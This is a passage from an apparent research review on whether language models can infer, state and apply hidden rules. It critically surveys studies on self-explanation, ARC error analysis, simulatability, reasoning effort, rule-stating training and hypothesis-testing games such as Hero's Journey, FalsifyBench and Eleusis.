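A tester can be more confident that a model follows a particular rule after training it to do so. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to label strings of five words or digits by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They included strings altered to show whether the model was following a slightly different rule, for example by replacing "cat" with "gato". On ten kinds of rule, the trained model labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly. When asked to state the rule, it failed on all 200 problems. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still stated none of the rules correctly for seven of the ten kinds.

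GPT-3 may have learned something narrower than the intended rules. When Sherburn and colleagues left one type of alteration, added text formatting, out of the training, its accuracy on strings altered that way exceeded 90% for only three of the ten rules. They also point out that testing can never exclude a rule such as "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", in which the second word never comes up. Without extra training, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it classified best. GPT-3, also without extra training, did so 7% of the time on its own best three.

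Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that a model can sometimes state a rule it has seen only as scattered examples in training. They trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as x + 14, each under a meaningless name, but never trained it to define a function. When they later asked what a named function computed, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct definition for most of the simple functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input. To check that it was not just writing common formulas, they measured how often it gave the same definition when asked about a different function's name.

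GPT-3.5 had more trouble defining functions that both multiply and add, but this does not show that it was following a rule it could not state. It could have memorised the outputs, because the inputs ran only from −99 to 98 and the training data contained each input-output pair about 13 times. Memorisation would not explain a correct definition as easily. Treutlein and colleagues repeated one of their other tasks, on hidden true-or-false values, with Llama 3 and obtained similar results.

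These two studies used different models, kinds of rule and training data formats, so they don't explain why GPT-3 failed where GPT-3.5 often succeeded. But they show that a failure to state a rule can be specific to one model and one way of asking.

### Recovering a rule from wrong answers

A tester can also try to infer the rule from the model's answers, without asking the model to state it. Wrong answers are especially useful because a right answer fits every rule that works on that input. Under the earlier rule [A,B,C] → [B+C,B+C,C], the correct output for [4,3,7] is [10,10,7]. If a solver answers [11,11,7], it may have added C to the larger of A and B, or it may have added 3 and 7 incorrectly. If it then answers [7,7,1] for [6,2,1], where the correct output is [3,3,1], the unintended rule explains both errors, and a slip in addition becomes much less likely.

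LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated this kind of inference for ARC's grid puzzles. They used wrong answers from more than 1,300 people, after removing those that looked like careless mistakes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take a program that carries out the intended rule.
2. Show a language model the program, the puzzle and one wrong grid, and ask for small edits to the program that would produce that grid.
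3. Run each edited program on the test input, and keep it only if its output matches the wrong grid exactly.
4. Run the surviving programs on the demonstrations to see how many they reproduce.

The method found a program for 49% of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of each model's errors. LeGris and colleagues call a program a partial match if it reproduces some of the demonstrations and an alternative rule if it reproduces all of them. The remaining programs reproduce none. The table gives each type's share of the errors for which the method found a program. The human figures cover all the puzzles, while the model figures cover 56 puzzles on which people and every model made errors.

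| Solver | Partial match | Alternative rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.9% | 1.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 20.2% | 3.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40.0% | 6.7% | 53.3% |

In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. Among people's partial matches on the easier half of the puzzles, 41% fitted only the first demonstration or first few, and 17% only the last. The researchers suggest that people check demonstrations in order and stop once a rule seems good enough.

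Alternative rules, which are unintended rules in the sense used so far, account for very few of these errors. They may not be rare in general, because the study leaves out every unintended rule that gave the right grid.

The large "neither" group is the hardest to interpret. A solver who induced a rule from the demonstrations would normally choose one that fits at least one of them, so some of these programs may reproduce mistakes in applying a good rule. In another puzzle, the solver must arrange four copies of a grid in a square and give each a further quarter turn. Some people left out the turns. A program without the turns reproduces their answer whether they missed that part of the rule or noticed it but didn't carry it out.

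The search also starts from the intended rule, so it will probably miss very different rules. It found a median of two programs for each wrong grid, and a single grid can't show which of them, if any, the solver used. With a language model, a tester could get around this by collecting answers to many test inputs for the same puzzle, fitting programs to half of the answers and checking which programs predict the rest.

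### Correct definitions and faulty use

The opposite failure is to state a rule correctly and then not follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

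The models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misclassified about 28% of the examples in the classification task, but the reported failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this scale for making the numbers look bigger. The post halves the figures for all three tasks, although the researchers had doubled only the classification figure.

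Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so anyone who can define a haiku can be trusted to recognise one. A model that defines a concept and then misuses it would therefore have a kind of misunderstanding that people do not have. The post's other, more serious criticism is that students often memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study tested no people. The researchers give examples of errors they think a person who knew the concept would not make, but without human scores nobody can say how unusual the models' failure rates are.

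The definitions are also weak evidence that a model has the rule in a usable form, because textbooks define all these concepts and the models could have written the definitions from memory. Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes in applying a rule, since a model can know that a haiku has 17 syllables and still miscount them.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate prompt, judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time and o3-mini's less than 2% of the time. A model that consistently followed one wrong rule would pass this test, so GPT-4o's errors cannot all come from a stable misunderstanding.

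Gaps of this kind vary greatly between tasks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly identified what a story character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using this knowledge. On another set of stories, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at the applied questions than at the recognition questions.

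A gap can also exist when the averages are equal. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on a game in which competing firms choose where to locate. With one type of prompt, GPT-5-mini described the correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried it out in 25.9%, which the paper interprets as a closed gap. But its table lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The figures are consistent if GPT-5-mini described the strategy without using it in four of 27 cases and used it without describing it in four others.

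### Predicting the next answer from the stated rule

If a model's stated rule guides its answers, the rule should help an outsider predict them, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this property simulatability. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, anyone can use it to predict which requests the model will refuse.

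*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. It then guesses again with the model's explanation in front of it. The value of the explanation is

uplift = (share of guesses right with the explanation) − (share right without it)

The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both. The comparison with the first phase is needed because a good predictor may guess most answers without help.

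*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied such a test to models' explanations of their own mistakes and odd behaviour. Across five predictors, from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. These explanations concerned open-ended behaviour, so stated rules for number lists or grids might do better.

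*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that a language model used as the predictor can bypass the explanation. When the explanation is a rule, a tester can avoid this by writing the rule as code and running it to make the predictions. The most informative inputs are those on which the stated rule gives a wrong output. If a model states the rule about the larger of A and B but correctly answers [3,3,1] for [6,2,1], it is not following its stated rule on that input.

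The tester should also collect the answers in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its own rule may follow it only for that reason. On ConceptARC, o3 gave its rules and grids in the same reply, so the close match between them is weaker evidence.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal activity can look for the rule there. The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to read information from that activity. For the list rule, a probe might be trained to read the value of B+C before the model writes any output. Sherburn and colleagues proposed, but did not carry out, a related test of whether a model uses the same internal components to label strings and to state the rule. If it does, the stated rule is more likely to describe how the model labels strings.

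A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. For the input [4,3,7], B+C is 10. If replacing the internal value for B+C with 12 makes the model write [12,12,7] instead of [10,10,7], that value helps produce the answer. Wessel's experiment, which raised accuracy by inserting activity from a longer prompt, provides this kind of causal evidence. A successful change on one input does not show that the model computes B+C the same way for every list. A failed search proves even less, because the rule may be stored in a form the probe cannot read.

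Researchers therefore have to check internal evidence against behaviour on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences fitted two rules, "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front", and all the models learned to handle such sentences perfectly. The rules give different results for a sentence like "The man who is tall can swim", which becomes "Is the man who tall can swim?" under the first rule and "Can the man who is tall swim?" under the second. On sentences like this, the models split into two groups, one for each rule. A researcher who claims to have found either rule inside one of these models can test the claim by predicting which group the model belongs to.

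## How longer reasoning and training change each stage

A model's score on an induction test can depend heavily on how long it may reason. In *PBEBench* (2025), Naik, Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved between none and 94% of the same 64 problems, depending on its effort setting and output limit. Training can also improve one stage more than the other. On MIRAGE, training a small model on lists improved its answers to code problems much more than its ability to state their rules. Testers therefore need to report the reasoning effort, output limit and any relevant training along with the scores. Without these details, it is hard to interpret two 2025 studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether long reasoning helps induction.

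### Four games with hidden rules

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* tested induction with transcripts of chess, Texas Hold'em poker, a dice game and blackjack. Each game combined ordinary rules with special ones that the researchers invented. The chess game had eight kinds of piece, four with ordinary moves and four with special ones, such as three squares in one direction and then one square down. In poker, five cards of alternating colours counted as a straight.

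The models saw the moves or hands and their outcomes, and had to state the rule in words. The study had no test inputs, so it measured only rule accuracy. GPT-4o compared each stated rule with the true one three times, and the majority verdict counted.

The researchers tested four models without built-in long reasoning (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) and four reasoning models (o3, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). Most models found over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The reasoning models also did worse on special rules in the other three games.

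These comparisons are between different models, not between the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-V3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the version of DeepSeek-R1 in the test, so size may account for some of the difference. Size is a less likely explanation for o3, which was OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. GPT-4o also judged its own rules and sometimes accepted vague ones. If reasoning models tend to commit to more specific rules, a lenient judge would catch more of their mistakes.

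### How errors might build up

The researchers explain their result with a mathematical model of a reasoning chain. At each step, the solver poses a smaller question, answers it and adjusts its current guess at the rule. In a simplified version with one dimension, let eₖ be the error in the guess after step k:

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ + γεₖ

Here α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the question is aimed, εₖ is random error in the answer, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the solver adjusts its guess. If α is negative, the solver is asking misleading questions, and each step makes the existing error larger. If σ² is the variance of the random error, the expected squared error is

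Eₖ = (1 − γα)²Eₖ₋₁ + γ²σ²

Suppose γ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and the squared error starts at 4. With well-aimed questions (α = 0.8), the error falls to 1.69, 0.86 and 0.56 over three steps. With misleading questions (α = −0.2), it rises to 5.09, 6.41 and 8.00.

The researchers also claim to prove that there is always a best number of steps, beyond which the error rises again, but this is wrong when α, γ and σ² stay the same at every step. In the well-aimed example, the error keeps falling towards 0.39. The proof assumes that random errors accumulate without limit, but each well-aimed step also shrinks the errors left by earlier ones. Extra steps could still do harm under the further assumption that later questions are worse than earlier ones.

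Two annotators reviewed each failed reasoning chain from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok-3-Mini. Mistakes in answering the smaller questions accounted for 79% to 95% of failures, depending on the model and game. Errors at the final stage, such as finding a diagonal shift but reporting a vertical one, accounted for at most 8%, so stopping at the wrong point seems to have been a minor problem.

The most common mistake, which the researchers call math overuse, made up 40% to 61% of failures. In one case, a model calculated the straight-line distance of chess moves and concluded that the piece could move anywhere within about eight squares. But the games often required calculation. For example, all four special rules in the dice game involve prime numbers, odd and even numbers, or differences between dice. The annotators also had no reasoning chains from the other four models for comparison, so the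 counts cannot show that long reasoning caused these mistakes.

The researchers tried three changes to the prompt: a template for listing the game's elements, proposing rules and checking them; an example of reasoning that avoided calculation; and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Using all three raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then outperformed the others. A single change sometimes worked better than all three together.

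Some of this improvement may have come from hints. The template suggests looking for "a prime number sequence", and the sample reasoning mentions alternating colours. Both patterns appear in the special rules. Even so, the reasoning models' low scores evidently depended on the prompt as well as their ability.

### Sequences of string replacements

In PBEBench, the rule is an ordered list of text replacements, similar to the sound changes that linguists use to explain how words evolved. For example, "replace bc with dc, then replace ad with ed" turns "abc" into "adc" and then "edc". In the opposite order, the result is "adc", because "abc" contains no "ad" for the first replacement to change.

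The smaller version of the benchmark has 1,008 problems, each with five input-output pairs and a rule of two to five replacements. In a related task, the model receives the correct replacements in the wrong order and only has to rearrange them. Naik and colleagues tested some models with reasoning switched on and off.

| Model | Find the replacements: off | On | Find only the order: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
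| Qwen3-32B | 1.8% | 41.9% | 36.0% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 36.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.7% | 35.8% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Not tested | Not tested | 85.1% | 97.5% |

Reasoning helped every model. The Claude models may have gained less on the main task because they had only about 2,000 tokens for reasoning, whereas Qwen3 could use up to 8,192 for its whole reply.

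The ordering task depends heavily on rule application, since a solver can try each order and see what it produces. Qwen3 gained about 40 points on both tasks. Long reasoning may therefore help induction partly by letting the model apply candidate rules and reject those that fail. This checking takes longer when there are more candidates. Some models tested the orders one by one, and as the number of possible orders grew from 2 to 120, their replies became four times as long and their accuracy fell from nearly 90% to around 40%.

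More effort also requires a higher output limit. The table shows GPT-5's results on problems with ten replacements and 50 input-output pairs, with one attempt per problem.

| Output limit in tokens | Effort | Solved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Low | 17% | 72% |
| 4,096 | Medium | 0% | 100% |
| 8,192 | Low | 61% | 3% |
| 8,192 | Medium | 39% | 61% |
| 16,384 | Medium | 81% | 5% |
| 16,384 | High | 69% | 23% |
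| 32,768 | High | 92% | 0% |
| 65,536 | High | 94% | 0% |

Whenever the researchers tested two effort levels with the same token limit, the higher level scored worse. At the 8,192-token limit, this happened because GPT-5 ran out of tokens, but a tester who used only that limit might conclude that extra reasoning harms induction.

The same thing happened when Naik and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the train problems of SLR-Bench. It solved 43% at low effort, 53% at medium and 47% at high. At high effort it gave no answer to 524 of the 1,000 problems but solved 472 of the other 476, which were probably easier than average.

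Even with a limit of 65,536 tokens, GPT-5 at medium effort and with one attempt solved only 15% of problems with 20 replacements and 1% of those with 30.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in scoring could explain part of the disagreement. PBEBench accepts any list of replacements that reproduces the given outputs, while the four-games study used GPT-4o as a grader and accepted only rules that matched the intended one. If longer reasoning leads a model to an unintended rule that fits the examples, its score rises on PBEBench but not in the games. This is plausible, because on ConceptARC without tools, o3 produced many more unintended rules at higher reasoning effort but hardly any more intended ones.

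PBEBench does not test the replacements on new strings, so in the version with five pairs, a solver could sometimes succeed by using a separate replacement for each pair. Naik and colleagues also ran a version with 50 pairs and at most five replacements, where this would rarely work. Accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.4% for gpt-oss-120b and from 40.6% to 39.6% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, so most of their success with five pairs probably did not depend on correcting each pair separately.

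The chess transcripts, however, may not be enough to identify the intended rule. The researchers guaranteed only three appearances for each piece. Suppose a piece must move three squares in one direction and then one down, and all three of its moves happen to go sideways, ending three squares across and one down. Another special rule in the study, "any number of squares in a straight line, then one diagonally", fits these moves equally well, since moving two squares across and one diagonally leads to the same square. A model that chose this rule would lose the point despite reasoning correctly.

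The prompts also differ. PBEBench's prompt specifies the only permitted operation and the maximum number of replacements, so a model can check each candidate exactly. The four-games prompt sets no such limits, and the model must give "the rule that best explains the episode" even though a chess game contains eight rules. In poker, a hand may also win for more than one reason.

To find out which differences matter, a tester could run the same model on both tasks with reasoning on and off, and score each rule it proposes against the intended rule and on new cases.

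### Training models to state the rule

Developers can train a model to state a rule before it answers, but rewarding the rule itself is hard. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary reward models struggle with induction because several rules may be correct. Rewarding any rule that fits the demonstrations can encourage models to write rules that just list cases, as happened on SLR-Bench. Two studies from 2026 avoid the problem by giving models examples of good rule-based reasoning and then mainly rewarding correct answers.

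*Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested models on visual puzzles with four answer options. The prompt could include similar solved puzzles. Three language models judged whether the written reasoning contained the correct rule, and their majority verdicts agreed well with human experts (kappa 0.78). The table gives results with three solved puzzles in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

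| Model | Correct answers | Correct rules | Answers correct when the rule was right | Answers correct when the rule was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.3% | 40.3% | 97% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.7% | 26.9% | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 25.6% | 96% | 17% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 36.0% | 21.5% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.5% | 3.2% | 98% | 25% |

On these puzzles, models were much worse at induction than at application, even those released in 2026. When they found the correct rule, they nearly always answered correctly. Wang and colleagues emphasise how often models answered correctly without the correct rule, but luck is enough to explain most of those answers, since random guessing is right 25% of the time. Gemini found the rule 44.3% of the time without seeing any solved puzzles, so those puzzles were not the only evidence for it.

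The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two stages. It first learned from reasoning in which Gemini 3.1 Pro analysed each solved puzzle, stated a rule and applied it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.25 for identifying irrelevant examples and 0.25 for citing the examples it had called helpful, but nothing for a correct rule. The researchers also removed about 80% of the image data and adjusted the model's attention so that it did not concentrate on the first image.

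| Solved puzzles in the prompt | Correct answers, before and after | Correct rules, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% → 24.7% | 4.4% → 3.4% |
| 1 | 25.2% → 35.7% | 2.7% → 16.3% |
| 2 | 27.3% → 37.6% | 3.7% → 18.9% |
| 3 | 27.5% → 38.5% | 3.2% → 20.8% |

After training, both scores rose only when the prompt contained solved puzzles. With three solved puzzles, the model found the rule 17.6 percentage points more often. If it was still right 98% of the time with the rule and 25% without it, as before training, its answer accuracy should have risen by about 13 points, but it rose by 11. This is only a rough check because the before and after figures may come from different samples of puzzles.

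With five solved puzzles, rule accuracy rose slightly further, to 22.2%, but only 69% of replies succeeded because many exceeded the model's length limit.

In the October study, Li and colleagues (a different group from the MIRAGE researchers) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of images that shared a hidden rule. They gave captions of the images to a text-only reasoning model, which wrote out how to find and apply each rule. They kept its reasoning only if both the rule and the answer were correct, and trained the smaller Qwen model on a mixture of this reasoning and plain answers. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the correct format and the correct answer.

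| Training | Average answer accuracy, 8 test sets | Rendered scenes (CLEVR) | Clock puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 53.4% | 43.6% |
| Examples with answers only | 60.1% | 61.0% | 40.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68.2% | 50.6% | 77.4% |
| Full method | 72.3% | 64.9% | 76.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of how to state a rule, produced 18.5 of the 22.6 points gained on average. The full method did much better than reinforcement learning alone on the rendered scenes but slightly worse on the clocks, a difference the averages don't show.

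### Whether better rules cause better answers

Rule accuracy and answer accuracy rose together in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and models with better rules also gave better answers in the October study. Better rules may have caused the better answers, but training could also have raised both scores by improving the models' perception of the images. A model might also compute an answer first and then write a rule to match it. In the October study, the examples always paired a correct rule with a correct answer, so the model may have learned to produce the two together.

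Wang and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing parts of the training. Without the rule-stating format, accuracy on the visual puzzles fell from 37.8% to 33.5%, the largest drop from removing any one part. But the untrained model scored 27.2%, so more than half of the improvement did not require that format. Removing the rewards for judging and citing examples lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

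A stronger test would replace the rule the model has written with a plausible wrong one. If the model's answers change to match the wrong rule, the written rule influences the answers. A control copy of the model, trained on equally long reasoning that never states a rule, would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra steps alone.

### Which models the published gaps describe

Many of the best-known gaps between the stages were found in models that their developers have since replaced. The gaps found with MIRAGE, SolverLearner and *An Incomplete Loop* were in models released in 2024 or earlier, and those found with ConceptARC and the four games were in models released in 2025 or earlier. These results still show what can go wrong, but they are weak evidence about current models. A high score on ARC's grid puzzles would not show that the gaps have closed, because the usual score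 measures only whether the grids are correct.

Evidence on newer models comes from different tasks. Wang and colleagues scored both the rules and the answers of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, but only on visual puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on some of Batzoglou's logic problems, which test induction, and GPT-6.1-Sol was tested on RuleTrek, which tests application. Neither test scores both induction and application on the same problems.

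## Testing agents that gather evidence and act over many steps

In most of the tests so far, the tester supplied the evidence and the model gave a rule or an answer. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions and sees their results, may also have to choose its own evidence or carry out a plan based on the rule. Each of these is another stage that can fail. The chance that an agent succeeds by finding and using the rule is

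P(enough evidence) × P(rule given enough evidence) × P(task completed given the rule)

An agent that has an 80% chance of success at each of three stages (gathering evidence, inferring the rule and acting on it) completes all three 51% of the time. An agent that gathers evidence and acts perfectly but infers the rule only 51% of the time has the same overall success rate. Rule accuracy alone doesn't distinguish bad reasoning from poor evidence, and an agent that applies a rule accurately to single questions may still fail to follow it through 20 actions.

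### Acting on a rule in Hero's Journey

*HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text adventure by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), tests action over many steps while keeping the evidence fixed. The player has to defeat a guardian, which normally takes four actions: go to the shop, buy a weapon, go to the guardian and attack. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger, and a role, such as berserker. A hidden rule based on these traits determines which weapon works in attribute tasks, or which extra step the player must take in procedural tasks. The rule takes one of four forms.

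| Form | Attribute task | Procedural task |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Class and role each add to the weapon's size | Class and role each add to the number of rituals |
| Compositional | Class sets the size, role sets the colour | Class sets the action (ritual or potion), role sets whether it comes before or after buying |
| Conditional | Class decides whether role controls size or colour | Class decides whether role controls the action or its timing |
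| Override | Class sets the size, but one role always requires the same weapon | Class sets the extra step, but one role always requires the same step |

The player reads accounts of earlier fights, mixed with four that follow no pattern, and then faces a guardian with a new combination of class and role. The accounts must overlap enough for the player to recover the rule. Suppose that a ranger-prophet needs a weapon of size 4 and a merchant-berserker needs one of size 2. These two facts don't determine the size for a ranger-berserker, but if a merchant-prophet needs size 3, an additive rule gives 4 + 2 − 3 = 3.

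The action budget allows one full attempt for each possible answer. With five possible sizes and four actions per attempt, the player gets 20 actions. Efficiency-calibrated success gives less credit for later attempts. If there are n possible answers and the player succeeds on attempt t, the credit is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

If the model is allowed five attempts, success on the first earns 1, on the second 0.375, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0, the same as a failed game. For the other measure, rule verbalization, the model states a rule in response to a separate prompt, and a language-model judge scores that rule from 0 to 1.

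A player who knows the options but not the rule can still earn credit by trying them in random order, which earns (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / (n − 1) on average. The table compares this baseline with the two strongest models and with people. The cells for models and people give efficiency-calibrated success, then rule verbalization.

| Task | Random order | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
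| Attribute, additive | 0.32 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.63 / 0.71 |
| Attribute, compositional | 0.23 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Attribute, conditional | 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Attribute, override | 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 1.00 |
| Procedural, additive | 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.35 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.71 |
| Procedural, compositional | 0.36 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
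| Procedural, conditional | 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.57 |
| Procedural, override | 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.71 |

On average, people scored higher than the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 percentage points on efficiency-calibrated success and 30 on rule verbalization. Their lead in success came entirely from the procedural tasks, since GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.71 on the attribute tasks and people averaged 0.68. The human figures are only a rough guide, because seven people took part and each played one version of each task, whereas the models played 20. Zheng and colleagues also limited the models' replies to 512 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of those that reason at length.

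On all four procedural tasks, GPT-5.4-mini did worse than a player who tried each option once in random order. Failing to find the rule cannot fully explain this, since that player doesn't use the rule either. The model may not have recognised the options, or may have repeated failed attempts.

### Whether success came from the rule

Across the six models and eight tasks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. People who missed the rule generally could not finish efficiently, but some models succeeded moderately often with almost no ability to state the rule. The models' correlation was weaker on procedural tasks (0.36) than on attribute tasks (0.72). Neither correlation shows that the models acted on the rules they stated.

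In a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues varied how many useful accounts GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini received: none, one third, two thirds, all or twice the number needed to recover the rule. On most tasks, success rose until the evidence was sufficient. On four of the eight tasks, it then levelled off, as expected if the models were inferring the rule and extra accounts added no information.

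In the conditional attribute task, by contrast, success peaked at an intermediate amount of evidence and then fell. Copying can explain this pattern. If one of the weapons mentioned in the accounts is correct, a player who picks among them at random is right half the time when there are two, but only one time in six when there are six. The models' success followed this copying baseline more closely than it followed the amount of evidence about the rule.

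To measure how much having to act lowered performance, the researchers also asked two models to name the weapon or extra step without playing. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions exceeded its efficiency-calibrated success by 0.10 on attribute tasks and 0.27 on procedural ones. If it had chosen equally well in the game and acted without mistakes, its game score would have been at least as high as its question score, because later attempts can only add credit. The model therefore chose less well or made mistakes while playing, but it may have failed to work out the rule before acting rather than misapplied it.

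Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 lower in the game than on single questions for attribute tasks, but 0.11 higher for procedural tasks. The higher score may only reflect the credit the game gives for later attempts, which a single question does not offer.

Prompts designed to improve induction had mixed results. Hypothesis refinement, based on the procedure of Qiu and colleagues, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the compositional attribute task from 0.42 to 0.87. IDEA, which has the model revise its rule after a failed attempt, produced the largest average gain across both models and all tasks, at 0.10. ReAct, which has the model reason before each action, produced no average gain. No method reliably improved scores on the four procedural tasks, and hypothesis refinement lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on all four.

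### Choosing tests that can refute a hypothesis

In other games, the model also chooses its evidence. Many are based on an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was "any increasing numbers", but many people guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tested triples such as 8, 10, 12. These fit both rules, so they could not show that the guess was too narrow.

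*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with categories. The hidden rule might be "animal", and the model might see a bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates. On each of up to 20 turns, the model either guesses the rule or tests three new items, and with each test it must state its current hypothesis. A second copy of the same model judges each test and accepts it only if all three items fit the rule.

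A positive test uses items that the hypothesis covers, and a negative test uses items that it doesn't. Which kind of test can prove the hypothesis wrong depends on how the hypothesis relates to the actual rule.

| Hypothesis when the rule is "animal" | Relation to the rule | Test that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "Vertebrate" | Too narrow | Negative |
| "Living thing" | Too broad | Positive |
| "Carnivore" (which includes some plants) | Partly overlapping | Either |
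| "Mineral" | No overlap | Either |

If the hypothesis is "vertebrate", testing an ant, a spider and a snail together shows that it is too narrow. Replacing the snail with a hammer hides this, because the referee rejects the whole set. Logging the hypothesis lets the tester distinguish a poor choice of test from a change to a worse hypothesis. For example, a model that holds "vertebrate" and keeps testing mammals and birds is choosing its tests badly, while one that switches to "names with three vowels" is choosing its hypotheses badly.

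The 12 models found the rule in 12% to 75% of 100 games, and GPT-5.2-Chat did best. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often (correlation −0.78). GPT-5-Mini labelled how the hypothesis related to the rule on every test turn, and "too narrow" was the most common label for every model. The share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. These results do not show that negative testing is best in general, because Bertolazzi and colleagues chose starting items that would suggest overly narrow hypotheses.

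Poor hypotheses also contributed to the failures. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of partly overlapping hypotheses was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in successful ones. In 92% of its failed games, it considered at least one rule about spelling or other features of the words. That figure exaggerates the difference from successful games, which lasted only 5.6 turns on average, so it had fewer chances to propose such a rule in them.

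The log also shows models mistiming their guesses. Llama-4-Maverick made 6.9 guesses per game, often instead of running tests. Some stronger models stated the correct rule as a hypothesis but abandoned it or ran out of turns without guessing it.

### Knowing when to guess

Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s, puts a price on such mistakes. In the version by Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, a hidden rule such as "colours must alternate" determines which cards the game accepts. On each turn, the model plays a card, states its current rule and its confidence in it, and decides whether to make a formal guess. A correct guess ends the round, and the score is

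(31 − turns used) − 2 × (wrong guesses)

A language model translates each proposed rule into code, and a program marks it by comparing it with the true rule on 100 simulated continuations of the game. If the true rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, "only red cards" also passes, because both rules allow the same cards from then on.

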